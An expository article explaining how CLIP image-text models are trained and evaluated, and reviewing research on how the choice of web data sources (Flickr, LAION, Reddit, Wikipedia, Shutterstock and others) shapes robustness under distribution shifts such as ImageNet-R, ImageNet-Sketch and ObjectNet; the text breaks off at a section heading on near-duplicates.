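# Training CLIP on single web sources, and why mixing sources dilutes robustness

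## How CLIP is trained and how its robustness is measured

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training models to relate images to text, and also the name of models trained this way. A CLIP model has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers). Training adjusts both networks until an image and its own caption get similar vectors. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in 2021, after training them on 400 million captioned images from the web. They handled sketches, odd viewpoints and other unfamiliar test images far better than earlier image classifiers, and later experiments showed that most of this robustness came from the choice of training images. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP on six web sources separately, and found that training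 on a mixture of sources produced a less robust model than training on the best source in the mixture alone.

### Contrastive training

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word. The network learned slowly because many different texts can accompany the same image. Predicting only which words occur in the caption, in any order, was three times as efficient. Predicting which caption belongs to which image improved efficiency by another factor of four, and this became CLIP's training objective.

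Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs; OpenAI used batches of 32,768. The two encoders turn the N images and the N captions into vectors, and the model computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, a number between −1 and 1 that is highest when two vectors point the same way. The result is an N-by-N table with the true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N false pairs everywhere else. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

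ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption among all N in the batch. When it is close to 1, the loss is close to 0, and the loss grows as false captions become more similar to the image. A second loss of the same form compares each caption with all N images, and training minimises the average of the two. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities, and the model learns it along with its other parameters.

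Training CLIP doesn't require anyone to sort images into classes, so the training set can be as large as the supply of captioned images. OpenAI built its set by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. It did not publish the pairs, which is one reason outside researchers study CLIP on public sources.

### Zero-shot classification

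A trained CLIP model can classify images without any training on the specific task. Suppose the classes are banana, lemon and school bus. The text encoder turns "A photo of a banana" and the corresponding sentences for the other two classes into three vectors, and the image encoder turns the test image into a fourth. If the image vector's similarities to the three text vectors are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.21 (invented numbers) and the temperature is 0.01, the exponential formula used in training gives probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.1%, so the model picks banana. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly this way.

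The wording of the class names affects CLIP's accuracy. A name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classifiers, has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine. Radford and colleagues found that putting "A photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the name alone, and that averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

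### ImageNet and the four shifted test sets

The reference test set here is ImageNet, which covers 1,000 classes, many of them animals and everyday objects. A large part of its photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A natural distribution shift is a change from ImageNet to other unmodified images of the same classes. Researchers also use synthetic shifts, in which they alter existing images with noise, blur or adversarial perturbations. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and reported that robustness to synthetic shifts often led to little or no robustness to natural ones.

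ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of the four shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered 10,000 new images by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could, including the period when the photos were uploaded and the instructions given to crowdworkers. Models were still 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new images. People do about equally well on both sets, so the drop is specific to the models.

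ImageNet-R replaces photographs with renditions such as paintings, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos, which ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 renditions covering 200 of the ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ImageNet images in those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Training on heavily distorted images reduced the error on renditions, which tempers the pessimism about synthetic changes.

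*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which covers fewer styles but more classes. It has 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The images were collected by searching the web for "sketch of" plus the class name, and the results were cleaned by hand. AlexNet, an early deep network, has 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet but 12.0% on the sketches.

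*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tests classifiers on photographs that crowdworkers took of objects in their own homes, with the background, object rotation and camera viewpoint assigned at random. It contains 50,000 images of 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those shared classes, well-known ImageNet classifiers did 40 to 45% worse than on ImageNet, although the objects are mostly centred and unobstructed.

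### Effective robustness

Scores on these sets keep rising. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that a recent CLIP-type model scores 78.2% on ImageNet and 73.6% on ObjectNet, while an original CLIP model of the same size scores 68.3% and 55.3%. Some of the ObjectNet gain must come from the newer model being a better classifier, and a measure of robustness has to exclude that part.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the reference set and 75% on the shifted set, the other 90% and 76%. The second wins on both counts and yet loses 14 points to the shift, where the first loses 5. Their remedy is to ask how far a model exceeds what its reference accuracy would lead one to expect:

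ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the reference set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the accuracy on the shifted set that a baseline trend predicts, usually the trend of ordinary models trained on ImageNet. The difference ρ is the model's effective robustness, which is zero for a model on the baseline.

The definition is useful only because models trained on the same distribution fall close to a line when their shifted accuracy is plotted against their reference accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) fitted a line to the results of 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit.

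The relationship between accuracy on the old and new test sets is linear on a suitable scale. A line fitted to plain percentages must fail somewhere, because accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%. Recht and colleagues fitted such a line for ImageNet-V2, new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. It describes their models well, but it predicts a negative accuracy for a model with 15% on ImageNet. The probit scale removes the limits by replacing an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 0 and 100% become minus and plus infinity. Some papers use the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), for the same purpose.

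To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the baseline for some shift is a line exactly 1 below the diagonal on the probit scale. Model A gets 60% on ImageNet, which is 0.25 on the probit scale. The baseline prediction is therefore −0.75, which converts back to 22.8%. If model A actually gets 35% on the shifted set, its effective robustness is 12.2 points. Model B gets 75% on ImageNet, for which the baseline prediction is 37.2%, and 40% on the shifted set. Its effective robustness is only 2.8 points, even though it is more accurate than model A on both test sets.

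A model with high effective robustness is therefore not necessarily a good model. A change in training can increase ρ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also track the raw change in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness. The distinction also matters when mixing data sources, because adding a source may improve accuracy, effective robustness, both, or neither.

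### Moving along the line and moving the line

To test what affects the trend, Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a small benchmark with ten classes, using from 1% to 80% of the training images. Models trained on less data had lower accuracy on both the reference set and the shifted set, but they stayed on the same line. Changing the training time or model hyperparameters also moved models along this line. Sample size may have this effect because a larger random sample gives the model more to learn from while keeping the mix of images about the same. If drawings make up one in a hundred images in a source, they make up about one in a hundred in a random sample of any size.

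Training on a different source changes that balance, which sometimes moves the line. Models first trained on ImageNet stayed on the usual trend for CIFAR-10 but followed a clearly different one on wildlife photos from camera traps. A large training set does not guarantee robustness either. Among the models that Taori and colleagues tested, only more diverse training data improved robustness to several natural shifts, but one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

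These linear trends are empirical, although Miller and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues have derived such trends mathematically for simple classifiers. They also have exceptions. On tissue slides from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on a new one. On the four ImageNet shifts, the trends are stable enough to make effective robustness a convenient way to compare training sources, because it mostly removes the effect of dataset size.

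### What made CLIP robust

All of OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP models lay well above the ImageNet baseline. They shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues then fitted a classifier to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's training images. This raised accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Radford and colleagues could not tell whether CLIP was robust because its data was large and varied, because it learned from language, or because it had never trained on ImageNet.

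*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tries to separate five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, language during training, language at test time through prompts, and the contrastive loss. The subsampling results were enough to rule out size. Testing the role of language during training required new experiments, which the slides for the conference talk (Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*) show as a two-by-two grid of ImageNet or Flickr images, with or without language in training.

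For the ImageNet half they needed ImageNet pictures with real captions, and no such dataset existed. They built one, ImageNet-Captions, by tracing ImageNet images back to Flickr and retrieving the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written. After removing profanity and images outside the standard training set they had 463,622 pairs, and in 94% of them the text contained the name of the class. On these images they trained a CLIP model from the captions and an ordinary classifier from the class labels. The classifier was much more accurate, 48.7% on ImageNet against 31.5%, so a fair comparison has to use classifiers that saw only part of the images:

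| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CLIP, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

CLIP is slightly ahead on ObjectNet and slightly behind on sketches, and it is far less robust than OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

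For the other half of the grid, Fang and colleagues ran the reverse test on YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this set show effective robustness. The researchers took an image encoder trained only on the YFCC images with SimCLR, a method that matches two altered copies of the same image. To turn it into a classifier, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, labelled an image when exactly one class matched, and discarded the text. This left 1.7 million labelled images. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same source. Captions still supplied the labels, so language was not wholly absent, but the robustness remained when a plain text search replaced the text encoder.

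Prompts and the loss function did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Across more than a hundred prompt variations, any gain in effective robustness was no larger than the gain from mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses, which lowers accuracy and moves a model towards the diagonal. Encoders trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness. That left the training distribution, which Fang and colleagues concluded was the main cause.

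Later work agrees that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training data rather than from language supervision. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models trained on several web datasets were robust, while those trained on ImageNet-Captions were not and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy under distribution shift. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, an image-only method, on the same pictures and found comparable robustness, but language supervision helped with fine-grained distinctions.

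One objection to effective robustness as a measure is that the result depends on the reference test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with YFCC models on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference set, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference set was made from YFCC. A model tends to score low on a reference set unlike its training data. The baseline then predicts low accuracy on the shifted test set, and the model easily exceeds that prediction. When Shi and colleagues predicted shifted accuracy from both reference sets at once, CLIP's advantage diminished.

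This weakens the claim that YFCC is a more robust source than ImageNet. It weakens the finding about language much less, because that finding comes from comparing models trained on the same images. The problem should be milder when comparing web sources with each other, since none of them is ImageNet. However, YFCC comes from Flickr, as does much of ImageNet, so it may resemble the reference set more than other sources do.

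Fang and colleagues compared only two datasets, one of them with fewer than a million images. They showed that the source of the images matters, but not which sources to use in a training set or whether to combine them. Nguyen and colleagues studied both questions using six sources, each with at least five million image-text pairs.

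## Training runs on one source at a time

All six sources come from the public web, but they differ in who made the images, who wrote the text and how much they were filtered before training. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same CLIP model from scratch on each source alone, so the resulting models differ mainly in their training data.

### The six sources

| Source | Origin | Collection | Pairs used |
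|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | Photos with English titles or descriptions, filtered by OpenAI from a larger collection | 14.8 million |
| LAION | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | Images and alt-text from pages archived between 2014 and 2021, filtered with a CLIP model | 15.5 million |
| CC-12M (Conceptual Captions) | Unspecified web pages | Images and alt-text | 9.6 million |
| RedCaps | Reddit | Image posts from 350 hand-picked forums, 2008 to 2020 | 11.9 million |
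| WIT | Wikipedia | Images with English reference descriptions | 5.0 million |
| Shutterstock | The stock-image site Shutterstock | Images and captions crawled in 2021 | 15.5 million |

Alt-text is the short description that a web page stores with an image, for example to help blind readers. WIT here always means the Wikipedia source, although OpenAI also uses the name for its 400-million-pair training set, as short for WebImageText.

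The Flickr images went through two rounds of selection. In *YFCC100M*, Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) describe the parent collection of 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos, uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. They left out uploads that users had marked as "screenshot" or "other". They included as many videos and geotagged photos as they could, which make up about half the collection, and drew the rest at random. To check whether people who choose an open licence photograph different things from other users, the researchers compared the collection with 100 million public Flickr items under any licence. The frequencies of visual concepts, cameras, dates and countries differed by only 0.02% on average.

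In the second cut, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI dropped photos whose only text was useless as a caption, such as a file name or camera settings.

LAION's makers collected image-text pairs from Common Crawl, used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to compute the similarity of each image and its text, and discarded every pair that scored below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues drew a random subset of the remaining pairs, restricted to images tagged as unlikely to be unsafe for work. They estimate that filtering shrank the raw data for both YFCC and LAION by a factor of seven to eight. LAION's filter also links it indirectly to OpenAI's private data, since a pair was kept only if a model trained on that data gave it a high score.

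RedCaps relies more on choosing where to collect images. Its makers picked subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that have many image posts, mostly photographs and mostly not of people.

### The training recipe

Training on every source used a ResNet-50 image encoder and code from OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP. The standard run lasted 16 epochs, or passes through the training set, on eight GPUs with 128 image-caption pairs each. Each image was therefore compared with at most 1,023 wrong captions at a time, versus 32,767 in OpenAI's training. The learning rate started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve.

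These training runs are small. Sixteen passes through the largest source cover about 250 million image-text pairs, counting repeats. OpenAI trained CLIP on about fifty times as many, making 32 passes through 400 million pairs for a total of 12.8 billion.

A single trained model gives only one point on a robustness plot, so Nguyen and colleagues trained several models on each source, varying the number of training pairs and settings such as the number of epochs. They measured every model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on the four shifted test sets, converted the accuracies to the probit scale, and fitted one line per source. For ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, the horizontal axis shows ImageNet accuracy on only the classes that ImageNet shares with that test set.

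### Results on the four test sets

When ImageNet-V2 accuracy is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, models trained on each of the six sources fall on nearly the same line. ImageNet accuracy predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracy about equally well whether a model learned from Reddit, Wikipedia or a stock-image site. Anyone who tested robustness on ImageNet-V2 alone would conclude that the choice of source makes no difference.

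The other three test sets pull the sources apart:

- On ImageNet-Sketch, Shutterstock is the best source.
- On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of many kinds, LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock are well ahead of YFCC, RedCaps and WIT.
- On ObjectNet, with its household objects at odd angles, RedCaps has the highest effective robustness.

No source is best on every test set. Careful curation does not guarantee a good result, since Wikipedia, which volunteers edit closely, does not necessarily beat sources with little filtering. LAION and CC-12M, both made of alt-text from ordinary web pages, have similar effective robustness on all four test sets. The lines differ in both slope and height, so the gap between two sources depends on the accuracy at which one compares them.

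Nguyen and colleagues plot their accuracies without tabulating them. The models lie at approximately 5% to 40% on ImageNet, but the gaps between the lines are hard to put into numbers. For two of the sources, a separate experiment supplies some. Shi and colleagues trained CLIP on about 15 million pairs from YFCC and from LAION, using ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101, and tabulated average effective robustness with ImageNet as the reference set. Subtracting the average of the models trained on ImageNet gives each source's lead in percentage points:

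| Test set | YFCC | LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 6.2 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.2 | 16.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.3 | 6.1 |

These averages are rough because the models differ in accuracy, but they agree with Nguyen and colleagues' plots. LAION and YFCC are about level on ImageNet-V2, while on renditions and sketches LAION's lead is three to five times as large as YFCC's.

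OpenAI had seen something similar on other tasks before anyone compared six sources. Radford and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 CLIP model on the filtered YFCC photos and another on an equally large sample of OpenAI's own data. The two models averaged 29.6% and 30.0% across all the zero-shot tests, but their scores on individual tasks differed widely. The YFCC model was much better at naming flowers (48.6% against 21.7%) and birds (19.9% against 4.5%), and worse at naming car models (3.8% against 10.9%) and human actions (22.9% against 32.0%). Radford and colleagues suspected that each dataset contained more pictures relevant to the tasks on which its model did better. OpenAI's data included the YFCC photos, but they made up only 3.7% of it, so this overlap probably did little to narrow the differences.

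### Accuracy as a source grows

A source's line does not show how many pairs are needed to reach a given accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues examined this separately by training on random subsets of each source, from 1 million to at most 15 million pairs. They averaged the results over three random seeds and plotted zero-shot error on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a fall from 90% to 81% looks as large as a fall from 80% to 72%, because both remove a tenth of the errors.

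The rate at which error falls varies widely between sources and also depends on the test set. The plotted ImageNet errors range from about 95% for the weakest models to about 60% for the best. Sketches are harder, with errors of about 75% or more for every plotted model.

LAION and CC-12M have similar effective robustness on every test set, but their curves differ when the subsets are small. Models trained on two sources can evidently follow the same line while gaining accuracy at different rates as pairs are added. For someone who can train on only a few million pairs, that rate may matter more than effective robustness. A source with mediocre effective robustness could still produce the more accurate model on the shifted images if it raises accuracy quickly enough.

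Unlike the main experiment, the curves allow a comparison at equal size. At 5 million pairs, Wikipedia can be compared fairly with the other five sources. But Nguyen and colleagues describe these as initial experiments with minimal tuning. If the small runs kept the standard 16 epochs, a model trained on 15 million pairs also received 15 times as many updates as one trained on 1 million, so the curves would reflect the benefits of both more data and longer training.

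### Images, captions and filters change together

The experiment shows that the source affects effective robustness when the model and training method stay the same, but not which property of the source is responsible. Moving from Flickr to Reddit changes the pictures, caption style and selection rules all at once, and no run paired Reddit images with stock-agency captions. Fang and colleagues had shown that YFCC's robustness largely remains when a text search replaces the text encoder, which suggests that the images are responsible, but they tested only one of the six sources.

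The same goes for filtering. The data labeled LAION in the plots is what remained of Common Crawl after a CLIP model removed most of it, and an unfiltered sample might well follow a different line. Nguyen and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

The differences in size are a smaller problem because the lines are meant to remove their effect, though they don't remove it entirely. Wikipedia has a third as many pairs as the largest sources, so its models probably cover a narrower range of accuracies, and a line fitted to a narrow range is less certain outside it.

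It is also unclear what robustness means when the training data may contain the same kind of image as the test set. Shi and colleagues raise the concern that test sets built as shifts from ImageNet may be less of a shift for models trained on the web. For example, Shutterstock sells illustrations as well as photographs, so a model trained on it has seen many drawings, and its robustness on ImageNet-Sketch may mostly reflect that familiarity. Exact copies are probably a lesser concern. Radford and colleagues searched OpenAI's training set for duplicates of images from 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, though their check did not cover the six sources.

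The measurements are still valid, because effective robustness compares accuracy on two test sets, and neither has to be new to the model. But the conclusion is limited, because a source that helps with sketches may not help with other, unfamiliar kinds of change, and the results on ObjectNet suggest that it often won't.

### Whether the lines hold at larger scale

The largest training set in the main experiment has 15.5 million pairs, against OpenAI's 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues believe that their findings also hold for more accurate models, but they rest this on earlier work and not on larger runs of their own:

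- Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's performance improves predictably with computing power, and that accuracy under natural shifts follows a linear trend across models of different sizes, including one with a ResNet-50.
- The developers of OpenCLIP reported that their models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer share an effective robustness trend with OpenAI's models.
- In the subsampling experiments of Miller and colleagues, models stayed on the line even with 1% of the training set. Five to 15 million pairs are about 1 to 4% of 400 million.

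The experiments stayed small because larger ones would have needed too much compute. One of OpenAI's ResNet runs took 18 days on 592 GPUs, or more than 10,000 GPU-days, and each source needs several runs to trace its line. *Data as Foundation* (2026), the doctoral thesis of the paper's first author, Nguyen, repeats the three arguments unchanged.

The subset result is the closest to the evidence needed, since growing a dataset from one source amounts to taking a larger random sample of that source. However, Miller and colleagues demonstrated it with image classifiers trained on small benchmarks, not with CLIP. OpenAI's models were all trained on the same 400 million pairs, so they are good evidence that a line stays the same when network size changes, but not that six different lines keep their order.

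The OpenCLIP observation concerns CLIP and covers a large jump in data, but it fits poorly with the main result. If small models trained on public sources follow the same trend as OpenAI's models on a given shift, then the source can hardly matter for that shift. This would make sense on ImageNet-V2, where models from all six sources fall on the same line, but it would be surprising on sketches. The observation therefore offers little support for extending the differences between sources to larger models, as Nguyen and colleagues want to do.

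On the probit scale, the models in the experiment span about 1.4 units, from roughly 5% to 40% on ImageNet. OpenAI's best model, at 76.2%, lies almost a full unit beyond that range. Over such a distance, lines with different slopes can cross, which reverses the ranking of the sources even if both lines stay perfectly straight. Suppose two invented sources have the probit-scale lines y = 0.9x − 0.3 for source A and y = 0.6x − 0.4 for source B. For a model with 20% on ImageNet, the predicted accuracy on the shifted set is 14.5% for A and 18.3% for B, so B looks more robust. At 60% on ImageNet, the predictions are 47.1% for A and 40.2% for B, so A looks more robust.

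Even if each source's fitted line holds at scale, someone building a large dataset needs to know the slopes, not just how the sources rank among small models. Errors in those slopes matter more the further one extrapolates, so I am more confident that sources still differ at 400 million pairs than that Shutterstock is still the best of these six on sketches.

### ImageNet as a reference set

ImageNet is not a neutral reference for the six sources, because much of it comes from Flickr, as does YFCC. Models trained on YFCC may therefore score unusually high on ImageNet and look less robust than they otherwise would. In OpenAI's comparison of two equally large training sets, the YFCC model reached 31.3% on ImageNet and the other model 27.6%, although their averages across all tasks were almost equal, which hints at such an advantage. YFCC leads on none of the four shifts in the six-source experiment,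 perhaps partly because of its high ImageNet score.

This bias cannot account for the whole pattern. A source that gives unusually high ImageNet accuracy should look less robust on every shift, because ImageNet accuracy is always the horizontal axis. But Shutterstock looks more robust than RedCaps on sketches and less robust on ObjectNet. At least one of these rankings must therefore reflect how well the models handle the shifted images, unless the bias differs greatly between the full set of ImageNet classes and the 113 that ObjectNet shares.

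The more general remedy of Shi and colleagues, a reference set for each training distribution, needs a baseline with two inputs. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets, its predicted accuracy on the shifted set is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here expit is the inverse of the logit, and the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from regression on many trained models. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues built reference sets from them by searching the captions for ImageNet class names and holding out a balanced sample of the matching images.

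With the second reference set, average effective robustness falls from 2.59 to 0.77 points for models trained on YFCC, and from 5.96 points to zero for those trained on LAION. Among models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a combination, ImageNet accuracy alone explains little of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, with an R² of 0.216. Adding the LAION reference set raises this to 0.982. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard image classifiers.

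These zeros should be read with caution because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same models they then judged by it, which by itself pulls the averages towards zero. The method also worked well on models outside the fit. For OpenCLIP's models trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.59 to 1.30 points, although 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R.

The other, more fundamental reason is that a reference set drawn from LAION has the same kinds of images as LAION. If those include many drawings, a model that learns to recognise drawings will score well on the reference set, and the plane will predict high accuracy on sketches. The method then subtracts some of the benefit that the source provides. This is appropriate for testing whether CLIP models generalise better than classifiers relative to their own training data. It is less useful to a person choosing between Shutterstock and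 Reddit, who wants to know which source gives better results on sketches at a given ImageNet accuracy.

A full correction for the six sources would need a reference set for each and enough models to fit a baseline with six inputs. Shi and colleagues think this is possible in principle but resource-intensive. They compared ImageNet with only one web source at a time, so their result doesn't show how the web sources compare with each other.

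### When the architecture changes instead of the data

Nguyen and colleagues changed the data while keeping the network fixed. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, and they argue that architecture can matter more than the scale of the data. They replaced the transformers that CLIP models often use for both encoders with Mamba networks. A transformer compares every part of its input with every other part, while a Mamba network reads the parts in sequence and updates a running summary.

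The two models trained on CC-12M score 49.8% and 48.1% on ImageNet-O, another test set related to ImageNet. A transformer-based CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a dataset 167 times as large, scores 42.3%. This appears to contradict the view that training data determines robustness.

But the comparison with LAION-2B involves several changes at once. The image encoders of Shabtay and colleagues start from weights already trained on ImageNet, and their text encoders are pretrained language models with more than a billion parameters. The six-source experiment avoided this by training everything from scratch. A fairer comparison is with the transformers that Shabtay and colleagues trained themselves on CC-12M, again from ImageNet weights. The best of these scores 40.1% on ImageNet-O, which still leaves a gap of 8 to 10 points that the amount of data cannot explain.

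Shabtay and colleagues report accuracy and not effective robustness. Their figures do allow a rough check on three of the four shifts used for the six sources. The table compares one of their Mamba models with the best transformer trained on the same data:

| Test set | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.0 | 27.4 |

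The Mamba model scores 2.8 points higher than the transformer on ImageNet and 2.6 points higher on ImageNet-V2, about what one would expect if both models were on the same line. It does slightly worse than the transformer on renditions and sketches, so its effective robustness there is, if anything, lower. The new architecture therefore improves ImageNet accuracy but not effective robustness on these three test sets, which is compatible with the view that the training data determines the line.

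ImageNet-O remains the exception. It comes from the same work as ImageNet-A. Shi and colleagues leave out ImageNet-A because its makers deliberately selected images that fool existing models, and accuracies on it do not follow the usual trends. If ImageNet-O behaves the same way, ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts a model's score on it, and so gives no sound baseline for working out how much of the Mamba models' lead is effective robustness.

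## What the sources contain

Sources differ in their pictures, captions and filtering. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers have counted what some of the sources contain and retrained CLIP with one kind of content removed. Most of this work tests whether models do well on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch because they saw many drawings and other renditions in training.

### Counting renditions in LAION

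Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how common renditions are in LAION. They used a version with about 200 million images, which leaves out near-duplicates from the original 400 million. One annotator sorted 19,000 random images by texture. Images that keep the fine texture of real objects count as natural, even with a watermark or a fake background. Images with flat or simplified textures, such as most sketches, paintings and graphics, count as renditions. The rest are ambiguous, such as collages, pictures that are mostly text, and tattoos with much of the arm in view.

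The researchers used these labels to train two CLIP-based classifiers to sort the full dataset. One recognises natural images and the other recognises renditions, and an image on which they disagree counts as ambiguous. For the strict count, the researchers set each threshold so that 98% of the validation images a classifier accepted were correct. The classifiers miss many images at this setting (the rendition classifier finds only 35% of the renditions in the validation set), so the strict shares are lower bounds.

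| Share of renditions | LAION, about 200 million images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, strict threshold | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| Classifiers, default threshold | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| Hand-labelled sample | 26.2% | 1.6% |

The classifier figures for ImageNet cover its training set, while the hand-labelled figure covers 1,000 of its validation images. The estimates differ in level, but in all of them LAION's share of renditions is roughly 12 to 20 times ImageNet's. Even the strict bound amounts to 16 million LAION images. If the 15.5 million LAION pairs in the six-source experiment have the same composition, they include at least 1.2 million renditions, about as many images as ImageNet's whole training set.

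### Training CLIP without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used the strict classifiers to build LAION-Natural, a training set of 57 million images that are almost all natural. They trained CLIP on it from scratch and compared the result with CLIP trained on 57 million random LAION images. They tested both models on five sets of natural images and seven sets of renditions, taken from the ImageNet family and from DomainNet, a benchmark that includes clip art, paintings and quick doodles. Because the test sets are impure (of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous), they also used the classifiers to make cleaned versions.

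| Training set | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Natural tests, cleaned | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When the training data contains no renditions, accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests falls by more than half, while accuracy on natural images barely falls. The ratio between the two models' accuracies stayed about the same with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images.

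Effective robustness also falls on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where models trained on LAION-Natural lie much closer to the line of ImageNet classifiers than ordinary LAION models do. It barely changes on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. This is more direct evidence than any comparison of Flickr with Reddit, because the image source, caption style, network and training method all stay the same.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that much of CLIP's apparent robustness comes from training on images in the same style as the test images, and that generalising to a new style remains unsolved even with web-scale data. Their experiment supports this for renditions, but they did not control which objects appear in each group, so LAION's drawings may show different things from its photographs. The strict filter also discards ambiguous images, which make up between a quarter and two thirds of LAION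 depending on the threshold. Those images probably matter less than renditions, since replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions restored accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests to 40.8%.

Some ability to generalise remains. The score of 17.8% on unfamiliar styles is far above chance for tests with hundreds of classes, though a few renditions that slipped through the filter may have raised it.

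Shutterstock allows a similar comparison because it sells photographs, illustrations and vector graphics as separate categories. A CLIP model trained only on the photographs reaches 48.5% on ImageNet and averages 30.4% on a group of ImageNet shifts. Training on all three categories raises these figures to 50.0% and 41.2%. A 1.5-point gain on ImageNet would not normally come with a gain of almost 11 points on the shifts. A model trained only on vector graphics reaches just 12.6% on ImageNet but averages 22.3% on the shifts. The group includes tests made of photographs, so these averages do not isolate performance on sketches, but they suggest that Shutterstock's drawings contribute much of the robustness of models trained on it.

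### Near-duplicates of test images

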